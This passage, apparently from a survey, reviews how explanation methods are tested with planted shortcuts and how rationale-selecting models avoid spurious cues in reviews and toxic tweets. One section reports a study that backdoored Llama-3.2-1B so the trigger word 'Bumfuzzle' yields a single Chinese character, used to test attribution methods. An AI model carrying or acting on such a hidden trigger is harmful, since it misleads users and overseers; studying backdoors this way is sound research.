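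The three datasets were SST2, which contains film-review sentences of about 20 tokens; IMDB, which contains reviews about ten times as long; and Toxicity, which contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic.

### Scoring a ranking of words

Precision at *k* is the share of the shortcut's *k* words that appear among the top *k* words of the ranking. The mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all of them. Take the made-up sentence "a slow #0 but charming #1 film", where the order of the artificial words means label 0, and suppose two methods give these scores:

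| Word | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **#0** | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| but | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| charming | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **#1** | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both methods rank "#0" and "slow" as the top two words. Only "#0" belongs to the shortcut, so precision is 50% for both. But "#1" is third for method A and last for method B, which gives ranks of 3 and 7, where the best possible rank is 2. In a long review, a reader could find the second shortcut word quickly with method A and never notice it with method B.

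### Results for LSTM and BERT

A network represents each word as a list of several hundred numbers, so the gradient also has several hundred values per word. A gradient-based method must combine these values into one score. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Gradient × input multiplies each value by the matching number in the word's representation and adds up the results. LIME fits its simple model to versions of the text with different words hidden.

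The table shows precision in per cent, averaged over the three datasets. Integrated Gradients used two baselines, one made of zeros and the other of a special token (the unknown-word token for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT).

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 77 | 51 | 53 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
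| Gradient, mean | 37 | 33 | 36 | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Gradient × input | 100 | 60 | 87 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Integrated Gradients, zeros | 100 | 78 | 86 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Integrated Gradients, special token | 100 | 76 | 76 | 80 | 57 | 60 |
| LIME, 3,000 variations | 100 | 78 | 77 | 99 | 75 | 75 |

For the LSTM, random rankings scored between 3 and 6%, so every method in the table was much better than chance.

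No method was best in every case. The L2 norm was almost perfect for BERT but often found only about half of the shortcut in the LSTM, while gradient × input did well for the LSTM and badly for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has connections that skip layers, but they did not test this explanation.

Performance on an easy shortcut was also a poor predictor of performance on a harder one. For the LSTM on IMDB, gradient × input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision was only 35% when the shortcut depended on context. Its mean rank in that case was 212, so a user would have to read most of the ranking to find both words.

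The two measures can favour different methods. In the same case, LIME had a higher precision than the L2 norm (66% compared with 50%) but a much worse mean rank (82 compared with 22). LIME more often ranked the right words at the top, but the ones it missed could be far down the list.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method:

- **Norm or mean.** If a word's gradient has the values 3 and −3, the mean is 0 and the L2 norm is about 4.2. Averaging lets large effects cancel out, which probably explains why precision for BERT was about 42% with the mean and over 90% with the norm.
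- **Baseline.** For single tokens in IMDB, Integrated Gradients on BERT had a precision of 59% with zeros, 99% with the mask token and 28% with the token used to pad short texts.
- **Output.** Explaining the probability instead of the score before conversion to a probability made little difference except for Integrated Gradients. On BERT with the mask baseline, this change lowered precision for single tokens in Toxicity from 69% to 27%.
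- **Number of variations.** Raising LIME's variations from 100 to 1,000 increased precision from 67% to 98% in the same BERT task. Using more steps for Integrated Gradients rarely helped.

Each number comes from a single training run, so it is less certain than reporting two digits implies. But the gap between the norm and the mean on BERT appeared in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

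### Controlled tests since 2025

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of small tests modelled on unit tests, which programmers use to check one function at a time. Several of its networks are built by hand, so their inner workings are known exactly. One test showed that a popular library applied a step of DeepLIFT in the wrong place. The error score was 62.9 with the library's default settings and zero after the step was corrected.

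Their image tests place shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced version, every object appears equally often on every background, and in the imbalanced version, some backgrounds predict the object. For a convolutional network, the usual design for images before transformers, Integrated Gradients put 95% of the attribution on the object after balanced training and 53% after imbalanced training. For a vision transformer, it put 68% and 49% on the object. With the balanced networks as controls, the method separates the two kinds of training much less clearly in the transformer.

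For text, Lee and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They compared the attribution on this word with the positive attribution on the rest of the prompt:

| Method | Standard version | More strongly trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
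| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods ranked in the same order for both versions. Their scores differed widely between the versions, even though both responded to the trigger every time. The stronger training also reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 50% to 8%. Integrated Gradients ranked last, perhaps because it follows a straight line between the representations of two words, and the points in between don't correspond to any word. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also found that gradient and attention methods did badly on language models when the text contained distractors.

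Other recent benchmarks confirm that results depend on the network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight image networks, using real photographs without planted features, and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They kept only the pixels with the highest attribution, retrained the network's last layer on the reduced images and measured its accuracy. They then repeated the test with the highest-attribution pixels removed instead, and used the gap between the two accuracy curves as the score. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on a ResNet-50 and 3.3 on a Swin transformer. Adding noise to the path the method follows raised both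 scores to about 30. This approach works on natural data, but it measures whether the remaining pixels are useful to a retrained layer, which is less direct evidence of what the original network used.

Controlled data can help check such indirect measures. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) placed geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that carried no information about the label. In its tests, Average Drop, a common score based on how much confidence the network loses when given only the highlighted parts of an image, had the weakest relationship with the correct maps. On ordinary photographs, a nearly uniform grey map scored about as well on Average Drop as real heat maps.

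*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) also uses planted shortcuts, but in models that combine images and text, and measures how much of a prediction comes from each. When handwritten digits contained a planted marker, the image's average share rose from 39.6% to 74.9%. A warning system based on unusual shares flagged every tested case with an image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms. The test sets were small, with at most 15 examples per group, and the shortcut cases included only those in which the model had followed the shortcut.

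### Are planted shortcuts too simple?

The main objection to all these tests is that a stripe of noise or an invented word is much simpler than most natural shortcuts. A method that finds "#0" may miss gender in a face or a colour cast over a whole image. Bastings and colleagues chose individual words as shortcuts partly because highlighting words is a poor way to show more abstract shortcuts, such as overlap between two sentences.

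Zhou and colleagues accept that their artefacts are artificial and suggest using generative models to make more realistic ones. They still recommend that developers first train a network that must use a known feature and check that their explanation method reveals it. *AttributionLab* (2023) likewise defends artificial data as a controlled way to test methods before deployment. Lee and colleagues reply that only synthetic networks guarantee a known correct answer, that their tests imitate real situations, and that they include trained networks for comparison.

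These replies justify using planted shortcuts to rule methods out if the test network resembles the real one. If a method misses an obvious shortcut in a BERT classifier, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtle one in a similar classifier. Failure on a very different network is weaker evidence against a method. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, one feature cancels the effect of another, as when a fever medicine makes a normal temperature uninformative. In that test, Integrated Gradients had an average error of 0.175 on the handmade networks and 0.060 on trained ones, probably because the trained networks spread the cancellation over many units.

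A method's success at finding a planted shortcut is weaker evidence, since precision often fell when the shortcut grew from one word to two. Anyone choosing a method for a real classifier should therefore test it on their own data and type of network, using a planted shortcut of the kind they are worried about.

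## Beer reviews: models that select a rationale before predicting

Zhou and colleagues planted a shortcut in beer reviews, but the reviews also contain a natural one. Users of the website BeerAdvocate write a review and rate the beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste, as well as the beer overall. A beer that does well on one aspect tends to do well on the others. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, report an average correlation of 63.5% between the ratings in a collection of 1.5 million reviews. A sentence that praises the colour therefore helps to predict a good rating for smell, even though it doesn't describe the smell.

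This shortcut is easy to detect because, in 994 of the reviews, annotators marked which aspects each sentence describes. If a model's rationale for the smell rating contains only a sentence about appearance, the model has used the shortcut. The label is whether the reviewer liked the smell, the shortcut is whether the reviewer liked the appearance, and the minority groups are the reviews that praise one and criticise the other.

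### Selecting words, then predicting

Lei and colleagues introduced the select-then-predict model that most later work builds on. It consists of two networks, a selector and a predictor, which work as follows:

1. The selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of selection.
2. A random draw from these probabilities produces a mask *z*, with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for each of the others.
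3. The predictor reads only the selected words and predicts the rating *y*.
4. Training adjusts both networks to lower the expected cost.

The cost of a mask is

$$\mathrm{cost}(z) = (\hat y_z - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

where *ŷ_z* is the prediction from the selected words. The second term penalises long rationales. The third penalises gaps, because it counts how often the mask switches between 0 and 1. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a review need two switches, and three separate words need six. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so the two penalties together cost 7λ₁ for the phrase and 15λ₁ for the scattered words.

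Sampling a mask is not differentiable, so training draws several masks for each review and makes those with lower loss more likely. Training does not use the human marks.

Lei and colleagues measured precision as the share of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. Their model scored 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. An attention model that selected about as many words scored 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%.

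However, Lei and colleagues had weakened the shortcut first. For each aspect, they predicted its rating from the other four and kept the reviews with the largest errors, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews with much lower correlations between the ratings. Their results show that the method can find the right sentences when the other sentences are not very useful for predicting the rating.

### Why mutual information favours the shortcut

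Later papers mostly sort reviews into positive and negative, and describe the selector's objective as maximising the mutual information between the rationale *Z* and the label *Y*:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z)$$

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone reads the rationale, which is 1 bit if the two labels are equally common. *H*(*Y*|*Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a rationale points to the right label with probability *p*, equally often for both labels, then

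$$H(Y|Z) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is a practical substitute for this quantity, because the lowest loss that any predictor can reach equals *H*(*Y*|*Z*). (Lei and colleagues used squared error, since their labels were ratings on a scale.)

Nothing in this objective distinguishes core features from shortcuts. Suppose the training reviews come from two environments of equal size, such as two breweries. An environment is a part of the data with its own mix of groups, so going from one to the other is a group shift. The selector can quote either a phrase about smell, which is the core feature, or a phrase about appearance, which is the shortcut:

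| Phrase | Right in environment 1 | Right in environment 2 | Right overall | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell (core) | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.39 bits |
| Appearance (shortcut) | 98% | 80% | 89% | 0.50 bits |

We would therefore expect the selector to choose the phrase about appearance. In new reviews where appearance and smell agree only half the time, a predictor using that phrase would do no better than guessing, while one using the phrase about smell would still be right 85% of the time.

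### Invariant Rationalization

The smell phrase is equally reliable in both environments and the appearance phrase is not. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, use this difference to exclude shortcuts. They require that

$$H(Y|Z,E) = H(Y|Z)$$

where *E* is the environment. In words, once somebody has read the rationale, knowing which environment the review came from must not help to predict the label.

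In the example, the smell phrase leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty whether or not the environment is known, so it meets the condition. The appearance phrase leaves 0.14 bits in the first environment and 0.72 in the second. That averages 0.43 bits when the environment is known, compared with 0.50 when it isn't, so the phrase violates the condition by about 0.07 bits.

To apply the condition, Chang and colleagues train three networks, which they call players:

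- a selector, which picks the rationale;
- a predictor that reads only the rationale, with loss *L*₁;
- a second predictor that reads the rationale and the environment, with loss *L*₂.

Each predictor minimises its own loss. In the simplest version, the selector minimises

$$L_1 + \lambda\,(L_1 - L_2)$$

so it pays a penalty when knowing the environment improves the prediction. With ideal predictors, the smell phrase costs 0.61 whatever λ is, and the appearance phrase costs 0.50 + 0.07λ. The smell phrase wins once λ exceeds about 1.6.

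Chang and colleagues also prove that the core feature gives the lowest loss in the worst possible test environment. The proof assumes that the core feature has the same relationship with the label in every environment.

In the paper's theoretical example, a small difference between environments is enough to expose a shortcut. Three parts of a review each match the label 90% of the time, and the second environment differs only in that the core part is positive in 60% of reviews instead of 50%. The core part still matches the label 90% of the time, but a positive overall comment, which the example treats as a shortcut, now matches it 92.6% of the time, and a negative one 86.7%. However, this breaks the condition by only about 0.002 bits, which would be hard to detect in the losses of real networks.

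### Punctuation in film reviews and correlated beer ratings

Chang and colleagues first tested the method with a planted shortcut. They put a comma or a full stop at the start of each sentence in a set of film reviews. The punctuation matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% and 30% in the two halves of the test data. The plain select-then-predict model included the planted punctuation in 78% of its test rationales and was 72% accurate. The invariant model never included it and was 87% accurate.

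Chang and colleagues chose settings for both methods by accuracy on validation reviews where the punctuation matched the label half the time, so settings that led a model to use the punctuation would have scored badly. This helped both methods, but probably the invariant method more, because it has an extra setting, λ.

The beer review experiments kept the strongest correlations between aspects, the opposite of what Lei and colleagues did. The first training environment came from the quarter of reviews whose target rating was easiest to predict from the other aspects, and the second came from the next quarter. Each environment had 5,000 reviews. Every rationale was 10, 20 or 30 consecutive words.

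The table gives the F1 score for overlap with the human marks, in per cent. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The "complement" method adds a predictor that reads the unselected words, and trains the selector to leave nothing useful for it:

| Length | Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | Plain | 8.1 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| 10 words | Complement | 9.5 | 32.6 | 10.7 |
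| 10 words | Invariant | 29.4 | 32.4 | 24.9 |
| 20 words | Plain | 12.3 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| 20 words | Complement | 14.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
| 20 words | Invariant | 53.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |
| 30 words | Plain | 29.3 | 48.0 | 24.5 |
| 30 words | Complement | 14.0 | 39.7 | 28.2 |
| 30 words | Invariant | 60.7 | 53.8 | 33.9 |

The invariant method was best in eight of the nine comparisons and nearly tied in the other. Its lead was largest for appearance, where the plain method's 20-word rationales had a precision of only 13.5%. Lei and colleagues had reached 96.3% on the same aspect with rationales of similar length. The stronger correlations are the obvious explanation for the drop, though the smaller training set and the requirement for a single passage may account for some of it.

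Validation accuracy was almost no help in detecting poor rationales. When the methods selected 20 words to predict the appearance rating, the complement method had the highest validation accuracy, at 82.6%, but only 15.6% of its selected words were about appearance. The invariant method had 81.3% accuracy, and 58.0% of its selected words were about appearance. The complement method's training rewards the selector for including the shortcut.

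Chang and colleagues also showed rationales to crowdworkers and asked them to guess which aspect the model was rating. The workers guessed most accurately from the invariant method's rationales at every length.

### When nobody knows the environments

The method depends on the shortcut's reliability differing between environments. With a random split of the reviews in the worked example, the appearance phrase would predict the label correctly about 89% of the time in both halves, so the penalty would be close to zero and the selector would choose that phrase again.

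Chang and colleagues write that their method can rule out unwanted features without knowing them in advance. This is true in principle, since they suggest using the brand of beer as the environment, and brand is easy to record. But in their experiments, they built the environments from the ratings of the other aspects in one case and from the planted punctuation in the other, and both choices required knowing the shortcut. Other work applies invariant rationales to toxic comments, where the shortcut is a mention of an identity.

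Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, make the same objection and add that a given set of environments can expose only some of the possible shortcuts. They also cite a theoretical result that it is nearly impossible to divide a dataset in a way that eliminates every shortcut.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the invariant method had a lower F1 than the plain method in all nine combinations of beer aspect and rationale length. For appearance, with about 20% of the words selected, it scored 62.8% and the plain method 73.5%. But they took the invariant method's figures from another paper instead of running it themselves. In a second set of borrowed figures, for models that use BERT, the invariant method scored higher, with 36.7% against 25.2% for the plain method.

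The plain method's score rose from 12.3% in the 2020 experiment with 20 words to 73.5% here, a larger change than any difference between methods. Chang and colleagues had trained only on the half of the reviews with the strongest correlations. An invariance penalty has less to correct when the shortcut is weaker.

### Treating shortcuts as noise

Liu and colleagues also argue that any penalty of this kind makes training harder. A selector usually begins with more or less random words, which leave 1 bit of uncertainty. In the worked example, the smell phrase has the lowest loss when λ is above 1.6, but moving from random words to the appearance phrase still lowers the loss unless λ is above about 7.3. Between these values, the selector can therefore move towards the shortcut and get stuck there. With a much larger λ, the penalty can dominate the loss and obscure the difference between the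 core feature and noise.

Their alternative scores a rationale by what happens when it is removed. Let *X* be the whole review and *X*₋*Z* the review without the rationale. The selector maximises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y|X)\,\|\,P(Y|X_{-Z})\big)$$

where *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first and is zero if they are the same. If the label depends only on the core text, removing a shortcut changes nothing, because the core text is still there. Removing the core text does change the prediction.

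A numerical example from the paper makes this clearer. A beer's brand is good or bad with equal probability. Its taste and its appearance each match the brand 90% of the time, and the label for appearance matches the appearance 90% of the time. Taste then predicts the label correctly 75.6% of the time, purely through the brand. These probabilities give the following values in bits:

| Text | Information about the label | Average divergence when removed |
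|---|---|---|
| Appearance (core) | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Taste (shortcut) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Unrelated text | 0 | 0 |

Under mutual information, a selector that starts with unrelated text gains 0.20 bits by switching to text about taste. Under the new criterion, that switch gains nothing, so the selector can improve its score only by choosing the core text.

This makes the search easier, but does not help if the shortcut really is the better predictor. The average divergence after removing a part of the text is the information that this part adds to the rest. For one core feature *C* and one shortcut *S*, it follows that

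$$I(Y;S|C) - I(Y;C|S) = I(Y;S) - I(Y;C)$$

The left side compares the two features by the new criterion and the right side by the old one, so both criteria select the same feature. In the earlier example with smell and appearance, both select the shortcut by a margin of 0.11 bits. Liu and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the shortcut adds no information about the label once the core text is known, so the shortcut can't be more informative than the core text. The punctuation in the film reviews would violate this assumption, because Chang and colleagues chose it according to the label.

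The following F1 scores compare the plain method with the new one, as averages over five runs:

| Share of words selected | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 60.0 → 65.7 | 43.5 → 68.1 | 52.4 → 63.5 |
| About 20% | 73.5 → 84.1 | 67.7 → 73.6 | 47.0 → 54.1 |
| About 30% | 70.3 → 73.5 | 53.9 → 61.2 | 34.0 → 43.0 |

The new method was best in 17 of 18 comparisons, including those on three sets of labels for hotel reviews. The strongest earlier method selects words that produce the same prediction as the full text. The new method's lead over it was usually less than 4 points, but was 10.4 points for 10% rationales on palate. The large gain for aroma at 10% is partly due to an unstable baseline, whose F1 had a standard deviation of 21.7 points.

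The method also no longer guarantees that the predictor ignored the words outside the rationale. The predictor trains on the full review and on the review without the rationale, but never on the rationale alone, so its predictions can depend on comments about taste even if the rationale includes only comments about appearance.

### Selecting what the network represents strongly

*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, March 2025) addresses incomplete rationales. If a review contains two phrases about smell, each right 85% of the time with independent errors, the first provides 0.39 bits of information about the label and the second adds only 0.21. Once a rationale contains enough to predict the label, training does little to make the selector find the rest.

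Liu and colleagues checked this by replacing some of the words in human-marked passages with random words from the same review and giving the result to a trained predictor. Once about 60% of the words were marked ones, raising that share further lowered the predictor's loss only slowly.

Their new objective uses the predictor's internal representation of the rationale, a list of numbers just before the final layer. The selector minimises

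$$-\log \lVert \mathrm{Enc}(Z) \rVert_2$$

where Enc(*Z*) is this representation and the double bars stand for its length, or L2 norm. The predictor still trains on the classification loss.

The reason for using length is that a layer's weights usually respond to only some directions in the space of possible inputs. Training shapes these directions, so familiar features tend to match them and produce large values, while unfamiliar ones mostly cancel out. In the paper's small example, the weights are

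$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives the output (1, 1, 1), whose length is √3, and the input (0, 0, 0, 1) gives an output of zero. In the experiment with replaced words, the length kept rising as the share of marked words approached 100%.

With about 15% of the words selected, the F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Plain | Length of representation | Both objectives |
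|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

This objective does not exclude shortcuts. If the predictor has learned to associate praise for the colour with a good aroma, a sentence about colour will also have a strong representation. The method may therefore make a rationale more complete without making it better evidence.

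Liu and colleagues also tried the method on images. They sorted about 11,700 bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, as in Waterbirds, and used the birds' silhouettes as the correct rationale. The selector was a network that chooses individual pixels, and the predictor was a ResNet-18. Compared with the plain rationale model, the new model raised F1 against the silhouettes from 35.0% to 49.1% and accuracy from 81.3% to 86.5%. An ordinary ResNet-18 that saw the whole image was 85.0% accurate. In one example, the plain rationale model selected a small part of the bird and a large area of water, while the new model selected the whole bird.

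The reported figures imply that the birds cover about 14% of the image, so randomly chosen pixels would have a precision of about 14%. Precision rose from 33.3% with the plain method to 46.1% with the new one, so more than half of the pixels selected by the new method were still background. IoU also rose, from 21.3% to 32.6%, but this is not separate evidence, because IoU equals F1/(2 − F1) for any single pair of regions. Without accuracies for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, it is unclear whether the network relied less on the water.

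### Correlations that the selector creates

The shortcuts described so far were already in the reviews, but *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, May 2025) describes one that the selector and predictor can create together. Suppose every review contains commas and full stops, so the presence of either doesn't predict the label. The selector reads the whole review, and during training it comes to pick a full stop in 90% of positive reviews and a comma in 90% of negative ones. The selected punctuation then carries 0.53 bits of information about the label, more than the genuine phrase about smell in the earlier example. The predictor learns this code, which reinforces the selector's choices.

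In one example, the plain model's rationale for a positive rating of a beer's appearance was a single full stop. The prediction was correct, and the predictor did use the full stop, but the punctuation does not explain why the reviewer liked the beer.

Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to satisfy the penalties on length and gaps, so it chose 10% of each review roughly at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews was right only about 58% of the time when given the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real sentiment.

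However, this does not show that the selector had created a correlation. Since a dozen or so random words can be enough to identify a review, the predictor may have memorised the labels. It did not generalise well to the validation reviews, which fits with memorisation.

The second test is more direct. A third network, the attacker, learns to select words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select full stops from negative reviews. The attack succeeded at a very high rate against plain models.

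To correct the problem, they train the predictor to give each label a probability of 50% whenever it reads the attacker's selection:

$$\min_{\theta_p} H_c\big([0.5,\,0.5],\, f_p(f_a(X))\big)$$

Here *f_a* is the attacker, *f_p* is the predictor with parameters θ_p, and *H_c* is the cross-entropy loss. The full stop is then no longer useful. A phrase such as "a wonderful aroma" keeps most of its value, because the attacker will rarely find it in a negative review. Liu and colleagues prove that the predictor should still be at least 75% confident in such a phrase if it occurs no more often in negative reviews than in positive ones. After the correction, the attack succeeded only about half the time.

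The correction raised F1 in every comparison with the plain method:

| Share of words selected | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 48.8 → 57.8 | 63.7 → 66.6 | 58.7 → 62.0 |
| About 20% | 72.1 → 76.2 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 58.8 → 59.7 |
| About 30% | 65.7 → 73.3 | 52.0 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 43.7 |

Each of these figures comes from a single training run. The March paper tested the same correction with five runs per dataset and found smaller gains over the plain method: 0.6 points for appearance, 1.8 for aroma, 0.3 for hotel service and 0.9 for hotel cleanliness. The improvement therefore seems real but modest, and the 9-point gain for appearance is probably unusual.

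### What overlap with human marks measures

All of these papers judge rationales mainly by their overlap with human annotations. Prediction accuracy would be a poor substitute. On hotel service, for example, the attacker method raised rationale F1 from 33.5% to 47.1% while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%.

The scores depend on a rationale's length as well as its content, so they are comparable only between rationales of similar length. The 2020 results imply that the marked passages about appearance average 23 or 24 words. A ten-word rationale taken entirely from such a passage would have perfect precision but an F1 of only about 60%. A 30-word rationale must include some unmarked words, which limits its F1 to about 88%.

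The marked beer reviews are also nearly all positive. The set that Liu and colleagues used in 2024 has 923 positive and 13 negative reviews for appearance, and 848 positive and 29 negative for aroma. Since a review's ratings for different aspects tend to agree, most of these reviews probably belong to a majority group. Overlap with the marked text can show that a model selected the wrong sentence, but that mistake would have led to the wrong label in few of these reviews.

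A more basic limit is that overlap measures agreement with people, which is different from faithfulness. Brinner and Zarrieß measured both for a BERT classifier of film reviews. They estimated faithfulness partly by comprehensiveness, the average fall in the predicted probability of the right label after the highest-scoring words are removed. Three of the methods they compared were:

| Method | F1 with human marks | Comprehensiveness |
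|---|---|---|
| Brinner and Zarrieß's method | 0.473 | 0.518 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.728 |
| Gradient map, one version | 0.425 | 0.246 |

The last two agree with people almost equally well, yet removing the words that Shapley sampling ranks highest has about three times the effect. Brinner and Zarrieß note that comprehensiveness somewhat favours Shapley sampling, because that method also works by adding words and recording how the output changes. Even so, the F1 scores do not reflect such a large difference. Brinner and Zarrieß's own method looks for sufficient, complete and connected rationales, which suits how people mark reviews. They add that no method can produce rationales that are both human-like and faithful if the network does not reason as people do.

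For a select-then-predict model, low overlap is usually a fault of the model, not the explanation, because the predictor reads only the rationale. Liu and colleagues want rationales to explain how the text relates to the label, whatever a particular model does, and overlap is a reasonable measure for that purpose. It is less suitable for finding out what a model relies on.

High overlap does not settle that question either, because the selector reads the whole review. It could detect praise for the appearance and signal this through which words it selects in the aroma sentence, just as it can with commas and full stops. The prediction would then still depend on the appearance, even though every selected word would lie inside the human marks. A researcher could check for this by rewriting only the sentence about appearance and running both networks again.

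## Toxic comments and sentence pairs: do rationales help minority groups?

Few of the marked beer reviews belong to a minority group, so they are a poor test of whether a rationale improves predictions where the shortcut misleads. Toxic comments and sentence pairs provide more examples from minority groups. A select-then-predict model could help with these examples, but only if its selector leaves out the words behind the shortcut, since the predictor receives only the words that the selector keeps.

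In the harmless comment "My Muslim neighbours brought us soup when the power went out", a good rationale for "not toxic" might be "brought us soup". The rationale could also be empty, since a comment is harmless mainly because it contains no abuse, but it should not be "Muslim".

Negation words are harder to handle. Suppose the first sentence of a pair is "The museum is closed on Mondays" and the second is "Nobody can visit the museum on Mondays". The first entails the second, and a good rationale would select "closed on Mondays" and "nobody can visit". It has to include "nobody", because "anybody can visit" would contradict the first sentence. It would be a mistake to select only "nobody" and predict a contradiction from it.

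Ordinary networks make errors of this kind. In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022) trained BERT on FEVER, a collection of claims paired with evidence that supports them, refutes them or is insufficient. In the training set, 86.3% of claims with a negation word are refuted, and only 1,267 of the 100,570 supported claims contain one. BERT's accuracy was 87.8% overall but 48.6% on supported claims with a negation word.

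### Invariant rationales for toxic tweets

Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, applied the three-player method of Chang and colleagues to 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. That method penalises a rationale if knowing the environment would improve the prediction. They defined the environments in two ways:

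- **Lexical.** A handcrafted word list sorts tweets into those with a neutral mention of a minority identity (such as "gay", "female" or "Muslim"), those with an offensive word for a minority, those with a swear word, and the rest.
- **Dialect.** An automatic classifier sorts tweets into African American English, white-aligned English, Hispanic and other. Tweets with markers of African American English often get a toxic label although the dialect only signals a cultural identity.

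The main measure was the false-positive rate, the share of non-toxic tweets that a model calls toxic. For non-toxic tweets that mention an identity, this is the error rate of a minority group. The networks were RoBERTa models, which are similar to BERT. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent, with F1 for the toxic class in the first column and false-positive rates in the others:

| Model | F1, all tweets | Identity mention | Offensive word for a minority | Swear word | African American English |
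|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 91.7 | 8.4 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 16.9 |
| Listed words deleted | 90.9 | 18.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 18.7 |
| Invariant, lexical | 91.0 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| Invariant, dialect | 91.0 | 3.4 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 |

Both invariant models more than halved the false positives on identity mentions but lowered overall F1 by 0.7 points. Simply deleting the listed words more than doubled those false positives. Chuang and colleagues suggest that no list can include every biased word, so other terms still introduce bias into the model.

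They also quote results for other methods from an earlier comparison that used a larger RoBERTa. Training on the third of the data that was easiest to learn lowered the false-positive rate on identity mentions from 10.2% to 5.9%. Combining the network with a second model that captured only the bias from swear words lowered the false-positive rate on swear words from 64.7% to 43.7%, but it also lowered overall F1 from 92.3% to 85.6%.

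On tweets that mention an identity, the lexical version made fewer false positives, but its F1 fell from 90.1% to 85.5%. These figures imply that it missed at least 7 percentage points more of the toxic tweets, and about 12 points more if half of these tweets were toxic. Chuang and colleagues attribute the lower F1 to chance variation in a small sample and to labelling problems. The improvement for offensive words is also weak evidence. The published rates for offensive words are all consistent with a group of just 14 non-toxic tweets, so the fall from 81.0% to 71.4% amounts to one or two tweets.

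The lexical environments do not suit the method well. In the beer reviews, both environments contained the shortcut, and only its reliability differed. Here the word list defines the environment, so a rationale that includes an identity word reveals the environment, and the penalty is zero. Suppose half of all tweets mention an identity, and that 60% of these and 20% of the others are toxic. With an empty rationale, the uncertainty about the label is 0.97 bits, or 0.85 bits for a reader who also knows the environment, and the condition penalises this difference. With the identity word as the rationale, the uncertainty is 0.85 bits in both cases, so the condition permits the shortcut.

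Dialects largely avoid this problem because a swear word can appear in any of them and may predict toxicity better in some than in others. That may be why the dialect version did at least as well as the lexical version on every false-positive rate.

The lexical version's success with identity mentions probably has another cause, which is how the models were selected. For each invariant model, Chuang and colleagues chose the saved version with the lowest false-positive rate among those whose validation F1 was within three points of the best. They describe this step only for the invariant models. They also did not test a plain select-then-predict model, so we can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of predicting from a rationale.

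The rationales were often uninformative. The full-input model wrongly classified three tweets as toxic, probably because of words such as "bullshit". The invariant model classified them correctly based on the verbs "blame", "have" and "keeps". For obviously harmless tweets, it tended to select no words. In a tweet that annotators had labelled toxic, it selected "beat" but not the surrounding insults, and classified the tweet as not toxic.

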